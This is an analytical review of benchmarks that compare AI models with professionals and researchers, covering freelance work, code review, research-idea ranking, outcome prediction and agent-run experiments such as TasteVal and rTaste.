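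In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three means little. Opus 5.5's lead over the 1600-point reference model is much clearer and implies the judges would prefer its work about 82% of the time.

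Scores are harder to compare over time. An early version of GDPval-AA used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 led it with 1428 points, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The reference model and the judging have since changed, so the difference between 1428 and 1866 doesn't measure progress. OpenAI has also published the requests and reference files for all 220 tasks, so developers can practise on them.

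### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, also compares AI work with a professional's, but AI does far worse on it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought past projects from freelancers and collected some others, for a total of 240. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, game development and audio production. They took humans a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

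For each project, three evaluators see the client's brief, the human's work and the AI's work. Each independently judges whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the human's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

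Manus, the best agent at launch, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 the top score had risen to 16.1% (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved this score, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. This is a large improvement in nine months, but the top score still represents fewer than 40 successful projects.

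The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but that is close to what chance would produce, because they rejected almost all the work. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of it would agree about 95% of the time. Comparing two AI systems' work, with three possible answers, is a harder test of the evaluators. They agreed on 56.9% of these comparisons, against 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as the AI work becomes more complex, though they double-check every project marked as a success.

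In 2025, GPT-5 beat the professional on 39.0% of GDPval tasks but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The acceptance rule probably doesn't explain the difference. When the second group of GDPval experts rated GPT-5's losing work, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so by those ratings only about 18% of its work was unusable. Counting all usable work as a success would probably have raised its GDPval score to around 80%.

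Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the projects themselves. Much of GDPval consists of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects more often require video, sound or three-dimensional models, which AI agents in 2025 had trouble checking. About 36% of the AI submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client asked for eight minutes. The freelance projects are also longer, and GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer. Grading may also contribute, because Remote Labor Index evaluators know which work is the human reference and GDPval graders do not.

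Neither benchmark covers a whole job. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or communication, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. GDPval requests also include most of the context. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed to know. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on both benchmarks to rise along with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are so self-contained that even a high score wouldn't imply that AI could automate a profession.

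### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Programming allows a direct check on automatic grading, because tests and a human reviewer can both grade the same code. The maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed change before merging it into the shared code. They care whether the change works and whether others will be able to read and maintain it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison on 18 real tasks from two large projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that work that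 passed the tests would need another 26 minutes of human effort on average, about a third of the time the original maintainers had spent on the whole task.

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is much stronger evidence. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that uses automated tests to score fixes to real software problems.

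The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to correct for inconsistency among reviewers. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's work, its corrected score is 34/68, or 50%. After the correction, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged. On average, the models' corrected scores were 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores.

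Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as being unnecessarily long or not following the project's conventions. They rejected others that passed the tests but broke other parts of the software or did not fix the original problem. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer changes that failed the tests and more whose only fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

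METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had only one attempt each, while a human programmer normally gets comments from the reviewer and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the share may be different for later models. METR also found that maintainers' verdicts improved about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4 points and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release.

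A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, is designed to apply the maintainers' standard automatically. It combines tests with a rubric graded by a language model, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. This could catch many of the faults that ordinary tests miss. But the scores depend on the model's judgment of what a maintainer would accept, and checking that judgment requires maintainers to review a sample of the same code.

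## Scoring research ideas against experts and later papers

*TastyBench*, an early benchmark from 2025, divides research taste into "strategic taste", which is choosing problems, and "tactical taste", which is designing experiments and interpreting results. Someone can be good at one of these three skills and bad at another. For example, a researcher might choose an important problem but run an experiment that could never settle it, or run a good experiment but overlook the odd result that mattered most.

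The cheapest tests of research taste compare a model's preferences or proposals with an answer key, without anyone carrying out the ideas. The answer keys used so far are experts' preferences, citation counts, later papers and the next steps that researchers chose for themselves.

### Experts' preferences

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote 135 new ones in response to a final set of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements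 in pairs and then revised their scores, each spending about ten minutes per proposal in total.

The first round of scores made a very poor answer key. When one researcher preferred a proposal, a researcher from the other discussion pair agreed only 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Overall agreement was no higher after discussion, at 49%. It reached 68% only for judgments that researchers had discussed and held with strong confidence. That figure comes from 65 comparisons, so it could easily be off by ten points.

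Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. But 23% of the disagreements were about facts nobody knew yet, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% were about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on 77% of them. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate combines scores from two people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

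Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of 19 models. With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a proposal. If all 19 models guessed independently, the top score would also be about 60% on average. Pure luck is a less likely explanation, however, because Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, and it improved by the same amount in a separate version where it scored one proposal at a time.

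Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question right. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points on average. Some of the gap between models and researchers may therefore come from a bias that developers could correct.

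The filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also limits the benchmark to cases where a confident reader finds one proposal obviously better. The 77% figure describes experts' agreement on these cases, and on the full set of proposals they barely agreed at all. A model that reached 77% would match experts on the clear-cut cases but might still be no help with the close calls that take up much of a research manager's time. The comparison also slightly favours the humans, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models judged alone.

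### Citations

Citation counts avoid the need for expert graders. *TastyBench* measures how fast a paper accumulates citations by fitting a straight line to its citation count over the first 15 months:

citations(t) = a + bt

The slope b is the paper's *citation velocity*. The project started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and narrowed them to 38 about improving mathematics, coding and reasoning. One language model summarised the core idea of each paper, leaving out the results. Another was given the ideas in pairs and chose which one a researcher should pursue. Its score was the correlation between the ranking produced by these choices and the ranking by citation velocity.

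Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told that only citation velocity mattered. Longer summaries of the methods barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results. The researchers conclude that the models do not have superhuman taste, but decline to say that they are worse than humans.

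That caution is justified, because the project has no human baseline, and human performance might be close to zero. NeurIPS reviewers' scores barely predicted citations among accepted papers, and TastyBench's minimum of 20 citations probably excludes most of the weak papers that reviewers are good at spotting. With only 38 papers, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.32 to be statistically significant, so the test could miss modest skill.

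Citation velocity favours methods that many other researchers can quickly reuse. That is reasonable for papers on training techniques, but it penalises work whose value takes longer to show. The authors also suspect that the measure partly reflects researchers' prestige or access to computing power. Since every paper in the sample was published, the test can't show whether a model would recognise an idea that fails.

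### Papers that appeared later

Research ideas can also be compared with the papers a research community produces later. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search a collection of papers from four areas of AI research, frozen at the end of 2025, and write research proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with 1,136 to 5,188 papers per area from January to August 2026. They tested six models with four sets of instructions, producing more than 90,000 proposals.

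The citation similarity of a proposal and a paper is the number of works that both cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If each cites 30 works and they share 10, the similarity is 10/50, or 20%. The score averages each proposal's similarity to its closest paper and each paper's similarity to its closest proposal, so a set of proposals cannot score well by copying one part of the literature.

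For ideas, a language model summarises every document in five parts: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model compares each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals. The score for one paper is

Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if at least one of the five proposals agrees with the paper on part i, and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ depends on pᵢ, the share of 2026 papers that agree on that part with at least one of their five closest 2026 papers. In machine-learning systems, 28% of papers share a problem with one of those five, but only 4% share an approach. The weights are therefore about 1.8 for a problem and 4.6 for an approach, so a correctly anticipated approach gets about two and a half times as much credit as a correctly anticipated problem.

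Zhong and colleagues then average over all the papers and divide by the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with one another. On average, the models reached 26% of this human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level for ideas is only 11% to 14%, because most papers differ from their neighbours. The proposals therefore anticipated a little over 2% of the weighted content.

The agents matched papers' problems and motivations far more often than the papers' approaches or plans. For example, one 2026 paper deals with AI models that must adapt to a changing environment without losing what they have already learned. It trains small add-on components while the rest of the network stays fixed. An agent that wrote about the same problem instead left the whole network unchanged and gave it access to a store of past observations. Of the three parts of taste, the agents seem to fall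 short more in designing a study than in choosing its subject.

Some of the gap comes from the test's set-up. Someone who published in August 2026 could respond to papers and model releases from that spring, but the agents could search and cite only work from before 2026. The 2026 papers may also resemble one another partly because their authors were following the same news. Four of the six models may have seen some of these papers in training, but this does not seem to have helped them, since they reached about 14% of the human level on ideas and the two models trained before 2026 reached about 26%. The number of proposals is not the main cause of the gap, because two of the models still scored far below the human level when they wrote as many proposals as there were papers.

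A more serious concern is that the three models that matched the most human ideas received the three lowest quality ratings. Eleven reviewers also rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas and was rated lowest, at 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but was rated highest, at 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. With only 16 proposals per model, the exact ranking is unreliable, but the pattern suggests that matching may measure something other than taste. For instance, vague proposals could be easier to match.

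IdeaTaste scores a large set of proposals together, which can reveal repetition. If a model wrote one excellent proposal and repeated it a thousand times, a test that grades ideas one at a time would not detect the repetition. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also assesses ideas as a group, by comparing the distribution of model ideas with that of human papers.

### Next steps that researchers chose

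*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tests whether models can choose a project's next step, a smaller decision than writing a proposal. Eight models saw the goals and results of recent machine-learning papers and chose between two next steps for each. One came from the paper's own discussion of future work and the other from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders and got credit only if it picked the paper's own option both times. The models earned credit on 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

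In a small pilot, people picked the authors' option 61% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have scored 50%, and their result isn't comparable with the models' scores. Simply picking the option worded more like the rest of the paper would score 80%, so a high score on this test doesn't require judgment about research.

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a test based on real sessions in which Anthropic researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher's next step sent the session off course for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better.

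Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. Anthropic acknowledges this and presents the test as a way to compare models over time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in everyday work, the researchers would have to go wrong in about two-thirds of their decisions for Mythos Preview to beat them overall.

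The second set checked whether the judge simply favours AI suggestions. The low win rate suggests it doesn't, though the judge may still have a smaller bias towards Claude's own way of reasoning. The session record also shows only where the researcher's step led. Nobody tried the model's step, so any judge would have to guess how it would have turned out.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

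Two linked studies show how inaccurate such guesses can be. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, who each wrote one idea for a new way to prompt a language model. For each of seven topics, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct, and selected the best. Another model rewrote all the ideas in the same style so that reviewers could not tell which ideas came from the agent.

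The 79 reviewers rated the agent's ideas more novel than the researchers' ideas, at 5.64 versus 4.84 on a scale of 1 to 10. The overall scores were too close to distinguish. The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas, since 37 of them came up with their idea on the spot, and the researchers on average ranked their submitted ideas in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also agreed only 56% of the time on which ideas were among the best or worst, when chance alone would produce 50% agreement. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS in 2021 agreed 66% of the time.

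Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out a random selection of the ideas. Each spent about 100 hours and wrote a short paper on the results, and 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
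| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model ideas lost their advantage and ended up scoring lower than the human ideas, though with only 43 projects that final difference could be chance. Their scores fell further than those of the human ideas, and this difference is statistically significant on all four measures. Careless execution does not seem to explain the larger drop, because reviewers rated both groups similarly on code quality and on how faithfully the project followed the original idea.

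The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before execution, they often assumed that a method would work, judged how exciting it would be if it did, and rarely examined the experimental details. Afterwards, they could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison. The models also proposed impractical experiments. Six of their projects called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Removing those projects did not change the conclusions.

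Expert ratings from before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among ideas generated by models, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterward. Ratings before execution are therefore weak evidence of which ideas will work, and they can consistently favor one source of ideas if its ideas sound more promising than another's. Experts can still catch some faults at that stage. In 80 of the 298 reviews in the first study, they linked to earlier papers to argue that an idea was not new.

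These studies used a model from 2024 and covered only prompting techniques, so the gap may be smaller for newer models or different in other fields. They still matter for interpreting TASTE, because its labels come entirely from people who had not seen any results. A model could predict those labels perfectly and still share the experts' mistakes about which proposals would succeed.

### The conformity objection

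All of these answer keys score a model on its agreement with other people. A model with better taste than its field would sometimes recommend directions that the field ignores or undervalues, and would lose points for them.

Baig and colleagues treat agreement with experts as useful in itself, because a model that can predict experts' judgments could stand in for their feedback in everyday research. This is a good argument for a model that assists with research, but a weaker one for a model that sets the agenda. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choices as correct, and they report a consistent preference for the other option as a fact about the model. On 24 of their 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the other option, so the models share some tastes that differ from the authors'. It is unknown whether those tastes are good. When a reader suggested scoring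 models by how well their proposals match later papers, TastyBench objected that this assumes real trends are the best ground truth, but admitted that its own test has the same weakness.

Zhong and colleagues, who did use later papers, tried to answer the objection that unmatched proposals might be overlooked opportunities. Half of the documents in their blinded review came from matched pairs of a proposal and a paper, and the other half had no counterpart. Reviewers rated the unmatched proposals 26 points out of 100 lower than human papers on expected success, compared with a gap of 15 points for matched proposals. Overlooked opportunities should have scored about as high as the papers, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched ideas are weaker and not merely different.

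The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Matched and unmatched proposals both trailed the human papers by about 11 points in overall rating. The gap in expected success was wider for unmatched proposals, but they scored only about 8 points lower than matched ones, and the rest of the difference came from higher scores for the unmatched human papers. Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the blinding largely failed, and some reviewers may have marked the proposals down for that reason. Most importantly, expected success is the kind of prediction that proved unreliable when researchers carried out the ideas.

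An average is also a poor measure of rare successes. Most unconventional ideas are presumably bad, whether a person or a model proposes them, but a field can gain a great deal from the few that work. In a more convincing test, researchers would carry out a random sample of matched and unmatched proposals. This would take a lot of expert time, since the 43 projects in the execution study took about 4,400 hours.

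## Scoring research choices by running the experiments

In the study by Si and colleagues, a single research idea took a researcher about 100 hours to carry out. Testers have since looked for faster ways to learn how ideas turn out. They can reuse results from published papers, let a model direct an AI programmer that runs the experiments, or limit every experiment to less than an hour. All of these designs compare a model's choices with experimental results, whereas Anthropic's TASTE benchmark compares them with researchers' preferences.

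### Predicting which idea worked

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better. For example, a model might have to predict which of two ways to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules would succeed more often. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, and only paired ideas that the same paper had compared, because different papers often use different settings. They counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as better, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

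This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and student annotators checked the test pairs against the original papers. Each test pair includes at least one idea published after June 2024, the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 initially got just over half of the test pairs right. Its accuracy rose to 77% after further training on the 6,000 older pairs, with access to papers from before June 2024. Wen and colleagues describe the models without this training as no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule makes this hard to tell. As in Trehan and Chopra's test, a model had to answer correctly with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. A score of about 50% could come from some skill combined with answers that change with the order, or from consistent choices that are right only about half the time.

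For a human baseline, Wen and colleagues recruited five researchers for each of five topics in natural language processing. The researchers judged 45 pairs in total, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic gives 27 (60%), but that means choosing the researchers after seeing their results.

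The researchers' votes matched the majority 75% of the time, but each vote helps decide the majority, so even five people flipping coins would match theirs 69% of the time. A difference of seven pairs out of 45 is weak evidence that the system beats experts. The evidence is stronger that a few minutes of expert thought is a poor substitute for running the experiment.

A model could also do well on published papers by picking whichever idea sounds newer, because authors usually report that their own method beat older ones. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts suggested by a language model, such as preferring specialised methods. Accuracy averaged 81% when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one. The system therefore seems to rely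 on such features a little, but they don't explain most of its success.

The most demanding test used unpublished ideas from the study by Si and colleagues, which no model could have read about. The system predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method and was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the ideas beat the existing methods. If two-thirds of them failed, always predicting failure would be right 67% of the time.

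### Smaller and newer models

A small model can learn this skill. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and used most of them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Under the same both-orders rule, it scored 77.1% on the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training.

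Much of this advantage disappeared outside the model's own field. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. The training and test ideas also came from the same years, so the small model may partly have learned which families of methods were performing best at the time. That knowledge is useful for choosing experiments, but it goes out of date.

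Both research teams tried to teach models to explain their predictions, with mixed results. As with human tacit knowledge, good predictions did not come with reliable explanations. GPT-4.1 learned to predict when trained only on which idea won, but training on its own explanations left its accuracy at about 48%. The small model's accuracy fell to 37.5% when it learned from written reasoning, and reinforcement learning later brought it back to about 71%. One version then began to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates.

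Current frontier models can usefully predict experiment results without special training. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected and tested 288 ideas for changing existing solutions to eight tasks from past machine-learning competitions. Models predicted the new score from the current code, its score and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. The squared correlation (R²) between its predicted score changes and the real ones was 0.49. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea Opus 5.5 scored highest from a large pool would on average capture √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from choosing the best idea.

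Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When an idea moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a move of about 1.2. Any forecaster with incomplete information should hedge in this way, and Opus 5.5's predictions were, if anything, slightly too bold. The paper's figures imply that when it predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8 (0.49/0.61, where 0.61 is the slope of its predictions against the outcomes).

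R² for Opus 5.5 varied widely by task, from 0.39 on identifying dog breeds to 0.94 on detecting toxic comments. The models that wrote the ideas were told to make half of them harmful, so the pool probably contained more obvious failures than a real shortlist would. There was no human baseline.

### TasteVal's Researcher and Coder

Besides predicting results, a researcher has to come up with experiments and decide what to do next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this by giving a model a fixed problem and letting it direct its own experiments. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second agent, called the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer. Two monitoring models check that the Researcher does not dictate code and that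 the Coder does not offer research advice.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks private to prevent contamination, but they published a similar one that they did not use. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool has 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. A reasonable first experiment would give each language an equal share, repeating the Zulu text to fill its share. The Researcher might then try filtering out spam or using less Zulu, but each attempt uses part of the budget.

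That budget is 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used to train AI models, within 120 hours of real time. The Researcher can see its score on a validation set, but its final score comes from a hidden test set. Each of 20 models made six attempts at each task.

For the human baseline, 24 experts acted as Researchers with the same Coder and limits. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its baseline.

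### Two ways to compare a model with an expert

The *compute multiplier* measures how efficiently a Researcher uses its experiments. If the best expert takes the full 40 hours to reach a final score and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If a weaker model takes 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4x result on one task and a 0.25x result on another average to 1x. They compare a very weak or very strong model with another AI model near its level, then convert the result to the human scale. *TastyBench* had already described research taste as a multiplier on computing power, but it measured taste through citations.

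The *performance multiplier* compares final scores and ignores how long they took:

performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score)

The naive score comes from a deliberately simple solution. If that solution scores 50, the expert 70 and the model 80, the performance multiplier is 30/20 = 1.5.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% CI) | Performance multiplier |
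|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval for the compute multiplier lies entirely above 1. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because it sets their typical run against the best of several human attempts. However, the intervals treat the experts' results as fixed, so they don't account for how much the baseline would change with different experts.

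Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% CI 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant acceleration.

Diminishing returns probably explain most of the difference. For example, an expert might achieve half of their final improvement in 2 hours, 80% of it in 10 hours and all of it in 40. A model that achieves 50% of the expert's improvement would then have a compute multiplier of 2/40 = 0.05. A later model that reaches 80% would have a result 1.6 times as good but a compute multiplier five times as high, at 10/40 = 0.25. Matching the expert would improve the result by only another quarter but raise the compute multiplier fourfold, to 1.

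As models approach the expert's level, steady improvement in their results can therefore produce accelerating growth in the compute multiplier. This could explain part of the change in December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the 3-month figure was stable when they varied the statistical method and the comparison models, but those checks all used the compute multiplier. The compute multiplier is more relevant to how much computing power AI researchers might save, while the performance multiplier better describes how much the finished work has improved.

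### What the models did with their experiments

Newer models keep improving their submissions for longer. 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their submission after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Models are also getting better at predicting results, but more gradually. Jaffe and Sherburn had them predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess (that an experiment will score the same as the one before it) and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

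Fable 5.1 was worse than the best experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so these experts measured that variation first and ignored any smaller gain. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually made one change at a time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had come up with anything new. A language model sorted 540 submissions into four groups, according to whether they tuned a known method, combined known methods, modified one or invented a new component. It labelled none of them "invented", and found no inventions among about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. It found none in the experts' submissions either (20% were tuned, 72% combined and 8% modified), so this doesn't show that models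 are less inventive than experts. The result suggests that a Researcher can do very well on these tasks without inventing anything, so a high score is little evidence of originality.

The tasks also give the Researcher an unusually clear measure of progress. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that withheld the scoring function and the validation set, so the Researcher had to guess what the final test would measure. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted these versions and might have done worse on them too, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would compare with experts under the same conditions.

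Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Deciding how to measure progress is a large part of most research, and the standard version of TasteVal makes that decision for the Researcher.

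The multiplier also depends on elicitation. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Separating the Researcher from the Coder seems to matter less, since Opus 4.8 scored about the same when it did both jobs itself.

### Letting agents choose the experiments

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let AI agents choose their own research questions. Six models read seven recent papers on natural language processing and proposed five small experiments inspired by each. Every model did this once alone and once as a team of copies. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold in advance, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points, and estimated the probability that the result would meet it. It also ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were.

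A separate agent then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on a single-GPU machine. This let Kanke check whether the agents that ranked the experiments had passed over better ones.

AI judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. It was easy for an experiment to be new, because the papers were only weeks old and few people had had time to follow them up. AI judges thought only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the paper in a way that few other researchers would think of. On one paper, all eight agents based on the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in the appendix.

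The agents were less successful at choosing among their own proposals. The experiment an agent ranked highest was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. The experiment it wrote down first was the favourite about as often, and in 47% of cases it was also the one ranked highest. The top-ranked experiment had an advantage of 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15, so the study doesn't show that ranking helped, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit either.

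The agents' forecasts were somewhat informative. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The agents averaged 0.192, while always forecasting the pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans did about as well, so the agents gained no measurable advantage from having searched the literature and being able to read the paper's code.

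A good experiment can also fail to pass its threshold. Four agents tested the same hypothesis about one paper, and the reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. The reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that failed, usually because it counted against the hypothesis.

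AI models made all of these judgments, so it is unclear how far human researchers would agree. Kanke tested the auditors by planting a defect in copies of ten experiments, and they caught eight without flagging any of the originals. This is some evidence that the auditors can detect unsound work, but not that they can recognise valuable work. Two of the three auditors were also among the models that proposed experiments.

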